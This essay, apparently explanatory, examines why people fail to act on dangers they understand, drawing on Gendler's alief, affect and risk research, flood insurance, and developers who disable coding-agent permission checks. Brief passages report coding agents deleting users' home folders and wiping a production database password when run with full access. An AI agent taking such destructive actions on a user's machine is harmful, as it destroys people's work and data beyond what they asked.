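# Why people fail to act on dangers they understand: belief, alief and the psychology of risk

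## What it is to understand a danger and not act on it

People often accept that something is dangerous and take no precaution against it. They live on flood plains without flood insurance, don't test their houses for radon (a radioactive gas that seeps up from the ground), and run software that they know can destroy their work. Researchers on natural hazards call this the "risk perception paradox". Risk perception is a person's own judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is, and people who judge a risk to be high often don't prepare for it, though one would expect them to. Philosophers reach the same problem by asking what belief is. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Belief*, point out that believing a claim typically disposes a person to act as if it were true, so a belief in danger that doesn't change what a person does needs explaining. Explanations differ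 over whether the fault lies in the belief, in the response that ought to go with it, or in how the person learned of the danger, and over whether there is any fault at all, since doing nothing may have been sensible.

### A householder and a developer

Take a woman who owns a house near a river and learns from a flood map that the chance of a flood there is 1% in any one year. That sounds small. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency, in FEMA's *Flood Maps*, nevertheless counts any place with a yearly chance of 1% or more as high risk, and the reason is that she will live there for a long time. Her chance of getting through one year dry is 0.99. If the yearly chance stays the same and one year's weather has no bearing on the next, her chance of getting through two years dry is 0.99 × 0.99, and of getting through thirty it is 0.99^30, or about 0.74. The chance of at least one flood is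 whatever remains:

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26

That is about 26%, the figure in First Street's *Flood Factor probabilities*, a guide to flood estimates for individual homes. (Adding up thirty lots of 1% gives 30%, which is a little too high, because it counts a run of years with two floods in it twice.)

The householder can do this calculation herself, agree that one in four is a lot, and still buy no flood insurance. In this example, she can afford the premium and knows that her ordinary home policy, like most in the United States, excludes flood damage. Owners in high-risk zones who have a government-backed mortgage must buy flood insurance, according to FloodSmart's *What's Your Flood Risk?*, but she doesn't have one.

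The other example is a software developer who uses a coding agent, a program in which a language model writes and runs code on the developer's own machine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a change from users opening and changing files themselves to handing over a task and letting the agent decide how to carry it out. The developer can make the agent ask before it does anything risky, or can switch the questions off. One way to switch them off in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is to type a setting whose name includes a warning, "--dangerously-skip-permissions".

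In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux explained why OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). It happened mostly when people gave the agent full access and ran it without a sandbox, a sealed-off area that keeps a program away from the rest of the machine. The model would try to make a temporary folder stand in for the user's home folder, and then delete the real home folder by mistake. Suppose the developer has read this explanation and still gives the agent full access.

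The householder leaves something undone, while the developer does something that speeds up his work every day. Only she has an official figure for her risk, but both risks accumulate. If the chance of a ruinous deletion were one in a thousand per session (an invented figure), the chance of at least one deletion over a thousand sessions, or four a day for a working year, would be about 63%.

### The terms

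Belief, in the philosophical sense set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), is the attitude a person has when she takes something to be true. She need not be thinking about it at the time. The philosopher Tamar Gendler gives some working tests for belief in *Alief and Belief* (2008): asking the person directly, asking her to bet, asking her what follows from her other beliefs, and looking at how she generally behaves. The householder easily passes the first three, but whether she passes the last is disputed.

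Beliefs also come in degrees, usually measured from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). One common way to measure how strongly a person believes a claim is to find the most she would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Leaving aside the long wait for her money, the householder should pay up to 26 cents for a ticket on a flood in the next thirty years. Believing in a danger is therefore different from believing that the harm will come. She believes there is a one-in-four chance that her house will flood in that time, and she can be completely confident of this while thinking that it probably won't.

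Affect is the good or bad feeling that a thing or a thought evokes. Slovic, Peters and colleagues, in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, call it a "faint whisper of emotion", quicker and slighter than outright fear. They contrast taking in a risk as a feeling, which is fast and mostly automatic, with analysing it, which is slow and uses logic and probabilities. The householder's 26% came from analysis and may not have evoked any feeling.

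An intention is a settled plan to do something, such as ringing an insurer. Efficacy is the belief that a precaution works and that one is able to take it, and a person can hold one of these beliefs without the other. A developer may be sure that a sandbox would protect his files but not know how to set one up. Or he may know how to turn the permission questions back on but doubt that they would help, because by the fortieth question in an afternoon he would probably click yes without reading it.

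In *Alief in Action (and Reaction)*, Gendler (2008) introduced the word "alief" for an innate or habitual tendency to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way. An alief combines a way of seeing the thing, a feeling and a readiness to act. In her best-known cases, people are alarmed by what they believe to be safe, like visitors who freeze on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. The householder has the opposite problem, which can be called missing alief, because she believes there is danger but feels no alarm.

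### From belief to action

In the simplest account, these states form a chain. A person believes there is a danger, feels uneasy about it, forms an intention to do something, and does it. Efficacy matters at the third step, since few people plan a precaution they think useless or beyond them. The account is too simple in at least one respect, because feeling can also come first and shape the belief. Slovic and colleagues report experiments in which telling people that a technology had large benefits made them rate its risks as lower, though the information contained nothing about risk. The chain is still good enough for asking where the process fails.

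Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock (2008), in *The Precaution Adoption Process Model*, argue for dividing the process into stages. People at different points face different obstacles, they say, so no single equation weighing pros and cons can predict who will protect themselves. They describe seven stages. A person is at first unaware of a hazard, then aware but unengaged, then undecided. She then decides either against acting or to act, and if she decides to act, she still has to start and, where it matters, keep going. They suggest that different factors matter at different stages. News reports may help to get her thinking about the hazard. Her decision depends partly on fear, worry, and her beliefs about the hazard's likelihood and severity and the precaution's usefulness. Once she has decided to act, she needs time, instructions and reminders. Weinstein and colleagues caution that these factors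 are only suggestions and that each hazard needs its own study.

If the householder's trouble is a missing alief, her chain from belief to action breaks straight after the belief. She knows the odds, but when it rains for a week she doesn't tense up or get ready to act. Because an alief ties feeling to action, its absence could also break the chain at the last step, so that she intends to ring the insurer but doesn't. Psychologists call a failure at that step the intention–behaviour gap.

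A closely related explanation holds that only the feeling is missing, since dread prompts precaution and the figure of 1% evokes no dread. This is hard to distinguish from missing alief by observation alone, but a frightening image should help. A photograph of a neighbour's ruined kitchen should get her to pick up the phone if she lacks only the feeling. If she lacks the whole automatic response, the fright may pass without prompting her to act, because she has no habit for it to trigger.

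Alternatively, the problem may lie in how she formed the belief. She read a number on a map, whereas someone who has carried wet carpets out of a cellar might believe the same number and respond to it quite differently. On this account, too, the failure comes after the belief, but she needs experience to overcome it, and she will probably never get that experience because she has a 74% chance of going thirty years without a flood.

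A more sceptical explanation is that she doesn't fully believe her house is in danger, even though she says 26% and can derive it. An example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* makes this seem less odd. Ben learns from an email that a bridge on his route is closed and realises at once that he must drive another way, but the next morning he finds himself heading for the bridge, and the day after he does it again. It is not obvious that Ben fully believes the bridge is closed.

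In the remaining explanation, the chain from belief to action is unbroken. Belief never produces action by itself, and two people who both believe it will rain will behave differently if one of them likes getting wet. The householder may have considered the danger along with her other beliefs and wants, and reasonably chosen to do nothing.

### Three cases that look the same

A house's lack of insurance does not reveal its owner's reasons, so it is easy to mistake many other cases for failures to act on a belief. Researchers held focus groups with 17 American homeowners in 2025. NAIC (2026), the association of US state insurance regulators, lists among the common themes low awareness of flood risk, a sense that the risk was low, and barriers of cost and time. Seventeen people are too few to show how common each of these is, but most of what they describe is not a failure to act on a danger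 they understood.

The plainest reason for not acting on a danger is ignorance. Someone who has never heard that her street floods has no belief to act on. But a person can know a good deal about a hazard without having formed any view about her own house. Weinstein and colleagues cite a 1986 survey in a region with high radon levels, where half the respondents said they had never thought about testing their homes. All of them knew what radon was, and most had got more than half of the questions on a knowledge test right. People are also readier to admit that others are at risk than that they are themselves. A general knowledge test therefore can't establish that someone believes she is in danger, so researchers need to ask what she thinks her own risk is.

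Other people have heard the warnings about a hazard and think they are wrong or exaggerated. They may be making a mistake, even a fatal one, but their actions match their beliefs. This is true of someone who believes AI is safe and uses it freely, and of a developer who has read about the deleted files and concluded that the same thing won't happen with the way he works.

A considered decision to accept a danger is the hardest case to separate from a failure to act on it. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the New York Fed, reports that the number of active flood insurance policies in the United States fell by nearly 900,000, or about 16%, between 2009 and 2023, while the average yearly cost of a policy for a single-family home rose by 82%. According to Carrier Management (2025), a study by the economist Jesse Gourevitch of the federal programme's newer, risk-based prices found that rising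 premiums were driving many households out of the programme, especially poorer ones. The study did not check whether they bought private cover instead. Presumably some of these households weighed the premium against the risk and dropped the policy, while others couldn't afford it, so neither group failed to connect a belief with an action.

It can be hard to tell whether someone has accepted a danger or is failing to act on it. The engineer Steve Yegge, quoted by Willison (2025), says that one of his favourite things is to give coding agents more and more freedom, to see how productive they can be. One agent "promptly wiped a production database password" and locked him out of his network. He calls running agents without permission checks "dangerous and stupid", and adds that people should do it only if they are willing to take dangerous and stupid risks. He may be willing to take them, in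 which case he has accepted the danger and there is nothing to explain. Or he may say this without it changing what he does.

Excluding these cases leaves a person who believes that the danger is real and applies to her, has not decided that it is better to bear it, and does nothing. Two of the five explanations imply that there are fewer such people than there seem to be. If people don't really hold the belief, many apparent cases are closer to disagreement. Or, if inaction is reasonable, many belong with the considered decisions, even when the person never spelled out her reasons.

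### Weakness of will

Philosophers have long argued about a related problem, weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains the standard sense of the term as free and intentional action against one's own better judgement. Plato's Socrates denied that this ever happens. Donald Davidson thought that it plainly does, and gave three conditions for it: the person does one thing intentionally, believes she could do another instead, and judges that, all things considered, the other would be better.

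That last condition distinguishes the two problems, because it concerns a judgment about what to do, while the householder's belief concerns a fact about her river. She can be sure of the 26% and never ask whether, all things considered, she ought to insure. If she does ask, concludes that she should, and deliberately spends the money on something else, she is also weak-willed. Richard Holton uses the term differently, for giving up a resolution that one made specifically to resist an expected temptation. His definition fits some developers, such as one who resolves on Monday to keep the permission checks on, knowing they will irritate him, and turns them off on Wednesday because they do. It does not fit the householder, who has made no resolution and may not be tempted by anything.

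## First view: the belief is there but the automatic response is missing

If the householder isn't weak-willed, something else must explain why she has no flood insurance. Gendler thinks that what people do from moment to moment depends much less on belief, and much more on automatic, habitual responses, than philosophers have assumed. If Gendler is right, a missing alief might be enough to stop a person from acting on a sincere belief, though she doesn't discuss such cases.

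### What an alief is

The Skywalk, a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, is 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Soon after it opened in 2007, a New York Times reporter watched a woman who held the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, and didn't dare move towards the middle. Gendler argues that visitors like her must believe the walkway will hold, since nobody with the least doubt would step on. But they also have an alief, whose content Gendler writes as a sort of outburst, ending "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

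She defines a typical alief as a mental state whose content is "associatively linked" and is "representational, affective and behavioral". Something in the person's surroundings, or in her own mind, activates it. On the Skywalk the representational part is the look of a cliff edge, the affective part is fear, and the behavioural part is a readiness to retreat. This readiness makes retreat more likely, but the visitor may still walk on. "Associatively linked" means that these parts tend to become active together because of the person's own experience or that of her ancestors. The visitor also has aliefs when she steps onto a wooden porch, but they agree with her belief that the boards will hold, so nobody has reason to notice them.

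The trigger can be a thought as well as a sight, and the person need not be aware of her response. Gendler also distinguishes an occurrent alief, which is active now, from a dispositional one, which the right trigger would activate. The householder would presumably leap up if brown water came under her front door, so she already has the dispositional alief, but looking at a flood map doesn't activate it.

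An alief needn't involve fear. Gendler once left her wallet at home in New Haven, flew to Baltimore and had to borrow cash from a friend. As she thanked him and explained that she didn't have her wallet, she was feeling around in her bag for it to put the money in.

Gendler calls her definition provisional and allows that some aliefs may lack an obvious feeling or a clear movement. She also wavers between a strict and a loose use of the word. Strictly, a person alieves a whole package (cliff, fear, retreat), but it is natural to say loosely that the person alieves that the walkway is dangerous. The loose use has spread. The Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, describes an alief as a "belief-like attitude, behavior, or expectation" that can coexist with a contradictory belief. This description makes aliefs sound like a second set of beliefs, which Gendler wants to deny.

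### Why she rules out lies, doubt and forgetting

People act against their beliefs for many familiar reasons, and Gendler considers four. One is to deceive others, as when a poker player with a winning hand behaves as if it were a bad one, but the woman on the Skywalk isn't trying to fool anybody. Another is self-deception, as when a mother who can't face the fact that her child has committed a crime tells herself and everyone else that the child is innocent. The woman on the Skywalk isn't deceiving herself either, since she will readily say that the glass is safe.

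Doubt doesn't explain these cases either. Someone may hesitate to leave her umbrella at home because she isn't sure the weather will stay dry. But if a man who shrieks at green slime in a horror film had doubted that the slime would stay on the screen, he would leave the cinema relieved that it had, and he doesn't. Forgetting doesn't explain them because Gendler was saying that she had no wallet while she was searching for it, and a visitor who forgot that the walkway was solid would do much more than hesitate. Gendler also distinguishes alief from what the philosopher H. H. Price called half-belief, which people drop when enough is at stake. She expects that she would cross a glass bridge to rescue her child but would still shudder.

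Gendler's arguments work well for the Skywalk but much less well for the flood plain. She says that her cases do not involve "discounting a low-probability outcome and hoping for the best", but the householder might be doing just that. Unlike the Skywalk visitor, who is certain that the glass will hold, the householder is certain only of the odds, so she can still hope to avoid a flood. Self-deception is also harder to rule out in her case because she has a motive for it. If she took the danger seriously, she would have to pay for insurance and would lose some sleep. Anyone who wants to explain missing fear by alief therefore has to rule out the familiar reasons again, and can't use Gendler's arguments to do it.

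### The bottle marked "not poison"

Gendler's main evidence that aliefs are neither beliefs nor imaginings comes from the psychologist Paul Rozin, who studied how people react to harmless things that resemble or have touched something disgusting or dangerous. In one experiment, people watched sugar go into two bottles, then chose which to label as sugar and which as sodium cyanide. They were reluctant to eat from the bottle they had labelled as cyanide. Rozin reported that they "knew this response was foolish, but felt the reluctance anyway".

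Gendler then turns to a follow-up from 1990, because these people might have been imagining cyanide. An experimenter opened a container of cane sugar in front of each person and poured some into two empty brown bottles. One label read "sucrose, table sugar". The other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison", and had a red skull and crossbones with the word "not" in front of it. Each person again chose which label went on which bottle. The experimenter half filled two cups with unsweetened red Kool-Aid, added half a spoonful of sugar from a different bottle to each, and let the person choose which to drink. People were still considerably reluctant to drink the one with the "not poison" sugar, although the effect was somewhat weaker than before.

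The participants didn't believe that the cup contained cyanide. If the label made them imagine anything, it should have been a cup without cyanide. Believing or imagining something means treating it as true in some way, if only for the length of a story, and none of them treated "this is cyanide" as true. Gendler concludes that a person can have an alief without accepting anything. The word "cyanide" kept its usual associations even with "not" in front of it.

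Two phrases can therefore set off different aliefs even in someone who knows they mean the same thing. A person may know that anything "not poison" is "safe to consume" and still react very differently to the two labels. Gendler calls this hyperopacity, and adds that someone with a phobia of the number 13 might not mind 7 + 6. Similarly, the householder has calculated that 1% a year means 26% over thirty years, but the two figures may still affect her differently.

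Because aliefs depend on association, nobody can alieve at will. A person can imagine almost anything by choosing to. She can't choose what to believe, because she can believe only what she takes to be true, and she will normally drop a belief when she learns it is false. An alief can persist even then, but she can't start or stop it by choice. The visitor may still be afraid after learning that the floor consists of five layers of glass, and about the only thing she can do on the spot is avoid the trigger. Gendler suspects that she herself would have to close her eyes.

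Aliefs can change slowly, though. Someone who crosses a glass bridge every day may stop hesitating as she forms new associations with the sight of the drop. Gendler connects this with Aristotle's view that people become brave by doing brave things, and with William James's advice to make useful actions automatic as early in life as possible. She also describes a quicker trick, which is to set her watch five minutes fast. When it shows 9:45 she feels hurried and gets moving, although she knows it is 9:40. The trick works even though she knows about it, whereas someone trying to trick herself into a belief would have to hide from herself what she was doing.

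### From too much fear to too little

The watch is Gendler's closest example to a precaution. Her belief about the time isn't enough to make her hurry, so she arranges to feel some urgency. The Skywalk and bottle examples, by contrast, show only that an unwanted alarm can hold a person back, not that people need to feel alarm before they act. Many people renew their car insurance every year without feeling anything.

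Gendler closes by discussing a story that David Hume retells about Themistocles, who told the Athenians that he had a plan that would greatly benefit them but had to stay secret. They had him explain it to Aristides, whom they trusted. The plan was to burn the fleet of the other Greek states, which lay in a nearby harbour, and so make Athens master of the sea. Aristides reported that nothing could be more advantageous, or more unjust, and the people unanimously rejected it. The historian Charles Rollin found this astonishing, but Hume did not. He wrote that the Athenians knew of the benefit only "under the general notion of advantage", and that it would have tempted them much more if they had known the details.

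Gendler takes Hume's point to be that alief may drive people's judgement of a particular case as much as belief does. Vivid particulars engage people's associations in a way that general notions don't. The householder is much like the Athenians, except that she is considering a danger rather than an advantage. She knows about her flood in general terms, as a 1% chance a year, so it has little influence on her.

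This is weak evidence. Hume was guessing at why the Athenians voted as they did, and his guess rested mainly on the view that people are usually too "unjust and violent" to pass up such a gain. Aristides had also described the injustice in equally general terms. But the story does suggest how people could sincerely believe something without being moved by it, and it implies that the householder should be readier to act if she pictures a particular flood in her own kitchen.

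Blumenthal-Barby, in *Welcoming the Concept of Alief to Medical Ethics*, explicitly applies the concept of alief to missing fear. Suppose a patient believes that she has a 70% risk of a side effect but alieves that it won't happen to her, and so doesn't talk about it or prepare for it. Blumenthal-Barby asks whether she has really understood the risk and can give informed consent. The real patients who prompted the question are a less clear case, because their problem sounds more like a failure of belief than a missing alief. They had advanced heart failure, and many still believed that they were on the way to a transplant even though they had been told in a formal letter that they were not eligible.

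The imagined patient does alieve something, which is that she will be fine. This is different from having no automatic response, but the phrase "missing alief" could cover either. The danger may trigger nothing, so that the householder reads the flood map much as she would read a bus timetable. Or the dry hall and the sound of the kettle, which she has come home to for twenty years, may trigger a contrary alief that she is home, all is fine and she can carry on as usual.

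These possibilities lead to different predictions. If the danger triggers no automatic response, it shouldn't matter how long she has lived in the house, and a neighbour who moved in last week should react just as little. A good alarm should be enough to get her to act, because there is no contrary response to overcome. If she does have a contrary alief, every dry year should strengthen it. An alarm would have to overcome that alief, and its effect would probably fade once she was back in her routine. She might also find precautions awkward or faintly silly, just as the visitor finds it hard to walk on glass. She should find it easier to insure a house she is just buying, before she has got used to it.

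Length of residence alone is a poor test of this view, because twenty years without a flood might also lower a resident's estimate of the risk. Researchers would need to compare long-term and new residents who give the same estimate.

The idea of a contrary alief fits some developers particularly well. One such developer has left the permission questions on but no longer reads them. He knows about other people's deleted files only from something he read once, whereas he has approved hundreds of requests himself without losing a file. His automatic response to the danger is now to say yes.

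A contrary alief is also a better explanation than an absent one on Gendler's own theory, because the person is actually in that state, and it should show up elsewhere in her behaviour, in slips like the hunt for the wallet. An absent alief explains inaction only if belief alone couldn't have moved the person to act. Gendler gives this assumption limited support. She thinks that aliefs probably drive moment-by-moment behaviour even when that behaviour agrees with people's beliefs, but she says that belief still matters to its "ultimate regulation". Clicking through permission questions is moment-by-moment behaviour, whereas a person buys flood insurance deliberately, once a year, with a form in front of her.

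### Whether alief is anything new

Gendler's critics mostly accept that people shudder on the Skywalk, but they doubt that explaining it takes a new kind of mental state. Mandelbaum's *Against Alief* poses a dilemma about the content of an alief. If an alief can have content that is true or false, such as "that bottle contains cyanide", it looks very much like a belief. Beliefs can also be unconscious, and they can also bring fear and a readiness to run, as the belief that there is a tiger in one's bed does. If an alief is instead only a string of associated ideas (cyanide, dangerous, avoid), it doesn't explain why Rozin's subjects avoided the bottle and not, say, the window.

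People also seem to draw inferences from these states. Fans will pay extra for clothes that a celebrity has worn, but far less if they learn that the clothes have been washed, as if washing removed the star's essence. Mandelbaum argues that a mere association with the star couldn't combine with what people know about washing in this way. He suspects that these states are ordinary beliefs, which people hold unconsciously and which contradict what they say. On this view, the householder with a contrary alief believes both that her house may well flood and that it won't, and she is acting on the second belief.

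Gendler can answer part of this. She left open whether the representational part of an alief is a full proposition, and association can be more selective than Mandelbaum allows. A dog that has learned to fear one stick will avoid that stick and not the whole garden. The laundry result is harder for her to explain. Mandelbaum says he would change his mind if there were a case where someone's beliefs change with the evidence while her alief, whose content can also be true or false, persists.

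Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, questions the two features that seem to make alief distinctive. One is that aliefs don't respond to evidence as beliefs do. In a well-known gambling experiment, people drew cards from four decks, two of which paid well at first but lost money overall. Antoine Bechara and colleagues found that players sweated slightly before drawing from the bad decks, and began to favour the good ones, before they could say what was wrong. Other researchers think the players knew more than they had reported. But if gut responses can sometimes follow the evidence faster than explicit judgement does, then insensitivity to evidence can't be what defines alief. The calm of someone who has lived by the river for twenty years isn't obviously a malfunction either. Her automatic responses were shaped by twenty dry years, which are real evidence, though a small sample when floods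 come about once a century.

The other feature, as Gendler put it in the abstract of an early draft, is that an alief produces a response directly, without combining with a desire. Nagel wonders whether the cases simply involve very inflexible desires. The visitor's desire to stay alive may be so strong that the mere appearance of a drop triggers it, and it outweighs her wish for a pleasant walk.

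Nagel's discussion of spider phobia raises a more serious difficulty for the missing-alief explanation. People with the phobia are as likely as anyone else to call it irrational, so if alief explains their fear, their automatic reactions should differ from other people's. Peter de Jong and colleagues tested this with several measures of automatic association and found no significant difference between people with the phobia and people without it. They concluded that people who aren't afraid have the same reaction and override it. Gendler could accept this, but she would then need to explain when belief overrides alief, which Nagel points out she has left largely open. Two neighbours might likewise have the same automatic response to the river and behave differently. The householder may feel a twinge of alarm every time it rains and ignore it.

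Existing categories may be enough to describe all this. Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, points out that philosophers already distinguish beliefs a person can readily report from beliefs she holds only implicitly. A conflict between what she says and what she implicitly believes isn't mysterious enough to require a new kind of state. One could also call her irrational for believing both a claim and its opposite, or say that her mind is divided into fragments that don't share information. Thompson warns that anyone who accepts alief will find equally good reasons to accept many other states. Gendler answers that alief saves the ordinary notion of belief. Without it, Gendler would have to say that the visitor doesn't really believe the glass is safe, or that the visitor's belief has little to do with how she behaves.

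A single explanation also may not fit all of Gendler's cases. The fear on the Skywalk might come from the way the drop looks, the fear in the cinema from imagination, and the hunt for the wallet from habit. Albahari (2014) accepts that alief is a real category but thinks that it explains less than Gendler claims, and that a person with a phobia of heights may need a different analysis from one who merely hesitates. Glüer and Wikforss object that if a state is different enough from belief, the behaviour it is meant to explain no longer looks like intentional action. That may be acceptable for a shudder, but it is a stranger claim about leaving a house uninsured for ten years, because people can usually give reasons for doing so.

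### The priming experiments

Gendler also relied on a large body of research on priming that has since been called into question. In a priming experiment, researchers expose people to words or images and then look for an effect on what they do next. John Bargh and colleagues asked people to make sentences from jumbled words, which included words about rudeness for some people, words about politeness for others, and only neutral words for the rest. Each person then went to find the experimenter, who was in a conversation that would last ten minutes unless somebody interrupted. Most of the people given rude words interrupted, compared with fewer than half of those given neutral words and almost none of those given polite words. In another of Bargh's experiments, people who had worked with words such as "wrinkle", "bingo" and "retired" walked more slowly to the lift afterwards. Gendler suggests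 that they were alieving something like "Old. Tired." without being aware of it.

She says such experiments played a central role in convincing her, and she thought hundreds of published studies had established the basic phenomenon "beyond any reasonable doubt". She drew from them the sweeping conclusion that, roughly speaking, everything people picture influences their behaviour, including what they reject as false, unless effort or habit holds it back.

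Other researchers later repeated several of the best-known experiments and didn't get the same results. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues ran the walking experiment with 120 people, timed them with infrared sensors, and found no slowing. In another experiment they led some experimenters to expect slow walking, and people slowed down after the words about old age only when their experimenter expected it. Gendler also cites experiments by Lawrence Williams and Bargh, in which people who had plotted two points far apart on a graph reported weaker attachment to their families and guessed that unhealthy food had fewer calories. Harold Pashler and colleagues repeated both in 2012, making sure the experimenter didn't know which points each person had plotted, and found neither effect. Mandelbaum illustrates pure association with an experiment in which holding a warm cup of coffee made people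 friendlier, but Christopher Chabris and colleagues didn't find that effect when they repeated the experiment in 2019.

Gendler's case that aliefs exist mostly survives this, because it doesn't depend on priming. The woman on the Skywalk can feel her own fear, and Rozin's subjects noticed their own reluctance and thought it foolish. But her claim that aliefs guide much of ordinary behaviour is much weaker than it looked in 2008, and explaining inaction by a missing alief depends on that claim. Someone who says that the householder doesn't insure because no alief prompted her must show that people seldom take precautions on belief alone. If anything, the Skywalk suggests the opposite, because on Gendler's account the visitors who walk out to the middle have the same alief as the woman clutching the guard, yet act on their belief anyway.

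## Second view: precaution follows feeling, and feeling does not follow probability

Many psychologists think that people seldom protect themselves from a danger unless they feel something about it, though fear may not always decide what they do. This claim is simpler than Gendler's because it requires only the feeling, not the rest of an alief, and more experiments support it. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues for it at length, using the difficulty of selling flood insurance as one example.

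### How a feeling could bypass a judgement

Most economists and psychologists who studied risk at the time assumed that people act on an assessment of consequences. The householder estimates how bad a flood would be and how likely it is, combines the two and decides. On this account, emotion matters only as something she expects to feel later, such as regret at having no insurance when the water comes in. Loewenstein and colleagues call this an anticipated emotion. They were more interested in anticipatory emotions, such as the dread or worry she feels while she is deciding.

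In their model, a danger can frighten a person before she has judged anything, as a sudden loud noise does. Her judgement of the danger can also frighten her, and it affects what she does partly through that fear. Feelings also influence judgement. In an experiment by Johnson and Tversky, people who had just read sad newspaper articles gave higher estimates of the risk of dying from causes such as floods and disease than people who had read happy ones.

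Loewenstein and colleagues argue that feelings about a danger don't simply rise and fall with judgements of it. If they did, this view wouldn't change anyone's predictions. A judgement depends mostly on the odds and severity of the harm, while a feeling depends much more on how vividly a person can picture the harm, how soon it may come and what she has been through before. They think that when the two diverge, the feeling often determines what she does.

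Some of this view's best examples come from insurance. In a 1993 study, people were willing to pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance against death from all causes, although the second policy covers terrorism too. A flood brings a much less vivid picture to mind, and people have been reluctant to insure against it even at heavily subsidised prices. Those who have been in a flood or an earthquake, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy cover. Kunreuther and colleagues found that this difference remained after they accounted for people's expectations of future disasters.

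### Feelings and odds

People picture a flooded kitchen the same way whether the chance of a flood is 1% or 10%. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that this is why feelings respond so little to probability. In several laboratory studies, people waited through a countdown that might end in a painful electric shock. The stronger the shock they expected, the more their bodies reacted, but the stated chance of getting it made no difference unless it was zero.

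Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people for the most they would pay to avoid an unpleasant outcome. To avoid losing $20, people offered $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid a brief, painful shock, they offered $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. If the offers for the shock had been proportional to its probability, people who offered $10 at 99% would have offered only about ten cents at 1%.

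These results explain overreaction better than inaction. If the householder felt any dread when she pictured her flood, she should be willing to pay a lot to avoid even a 1% chance of it. On this view, her lack of insurance makes sense only if she feels almost nothing. But the people facing a 1% chance of losing $20 presumably felt very little either, and they still offered $1 to avoid an average loss of 20 cents. Although they were only saying what they would pay, which is easier than paying it, they took the odds of a dull loss into account without much help from fear.

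### Liking a technology

In another account of feeling's role, Slovic and his collaborators proposed that people often judge how risky something is by how good or bad they feel about it, a rule of thumb called the affect heuristic. Risky activities tend to have large benefits, because people wouldn't put up with them otherwise. Yet the riskier people think an activity is, the fewer benefits they tend to think it has, as if a general liking or dislike determined both judgments. This fits well with the experiments described earlier, in which praise for a technology's benefits made people rate its risks as lower.

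Something similar may happen with AI systems. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people use more or less human-like versions of an AI financial adviser. The more human the adviser seemed, the more people trusted it to be competent and to care about them, and people who trusted it more saw less risk in following its advice. But people who knew a lot about finance saw a more human-like adviser as riskier. Trust in an adviser's competence is partly a judgement, so affect can explain only some of these results.

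The affect heuristic explains a different failure from the householder's, though. A developer who enjoys working with his coding agent may come to think it is safe and therefore switch off the permission questions, so his behaviour matches his belief. We need the other idea, that feeling can drive action independently of belief, to explain a developer who still rates the danger as high but feels relaxed about it.

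### The Iowa gambling task

The most striking evidence for that route comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Some of them reason normally but make decisions that wreck their working and private lives. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that they lack what he called somatic markers. When most people reconsider an option that has turned out badly before, they get a bad feeling, whether or not they notice it. Damasio thought this feeling works as a warning.

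Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, tested the idea with the card game that Nagel discusses. Each player starts with $2,000 in play money and chooses cards one at a time from four decks. Every card wins something, and some also carry a loss:

| Deck | Win per card | Total won in ten cards | Total lost in ten cards | Net result |
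|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

Players don't know any of this, or that the game will end after 100 cards. The bad decks look better at first. In one of them, the first loss, of $1,250, comes only after nine wins in a row.

In the five seconds before each choice, the experimenters measured the player's skin conductance, which rises with even slight sweating. After the first 20 cards, and then after every ten, they asked the players what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. The result that Nagel cites came from the healthy players, who soon began to sweat before choosing from the bad decks and soon turned to the good ones. On average they had a hunch by about the 50th card and could explain the game by about the 80th.

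Like the healthy players, the patients sweated after a win or a loss, but they never began to sweat before choosing a card. Several worked out which decks were bad, told the experimenters, and kept choosing from them. After a big loss, the patients avoided the deck that had caused it, as the healthy players did, but they went back to it sooner. Bechara and colleagues concluded that without such bodily signals, "overt knowledge may be insufficient to ensure advantageous behavior".

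This is very close to understanding a danger and not acting on it. But more fear does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that the patients would have beaten the healthy players if the risky decks had been the profitable ones.

### What the players knew

Open questions such as "what do you know about this game?" are a poor way to find out what people know, because they may not mention anything they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the game with 40 students. Half answered the original questions. The other half rated each deck and estimated how much it paid, how many cards in ten brought a loss, and how large the average loss was. From these last answers one can calculate what a player should expect per card:

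win − (losing cards in ten ÷ 10) × average loss

For the deck with the $1,250 loss, the right answers give 100 − (1 ÷ 10) × 1,250, or −$25. In every round of questions, starting at the 20th card, most students could identify a deck that had given them good results so far. Nearly all of those choosing well could also give figures that justified their choices. Maia and McClelland saw no need to assume an unconscious warning, and suggested that the sweating might result from what the players consciously knew.

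The sweating might not even have been a warning. The bad decks also had the biggest swings between winning and losing. When Tomb and colleagues redesigned the game to give the good decks the biggest swings, players sweated more before drawing from those, but still preferred them.

These findings count mainly against the claim that feelings steer people before they know anything. The householder already knows the danger, so the evidence from the patients matters more to her case. Maia and McClelland suggest that the patients may have been unable to break the habit of choosing the bad decks because they had won from them so often at the start. When Fellows and Farah shuffled the cards to remove the early winning streak, patients with the same kind of damage did about as well as healthy people. If these patients also lacked the anticipatory sweating, they chose well without it. The injury might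 also have kept the original patients' knowledge from affecting both their choices and their sweating, in which case the missing sweat was only another symptom.

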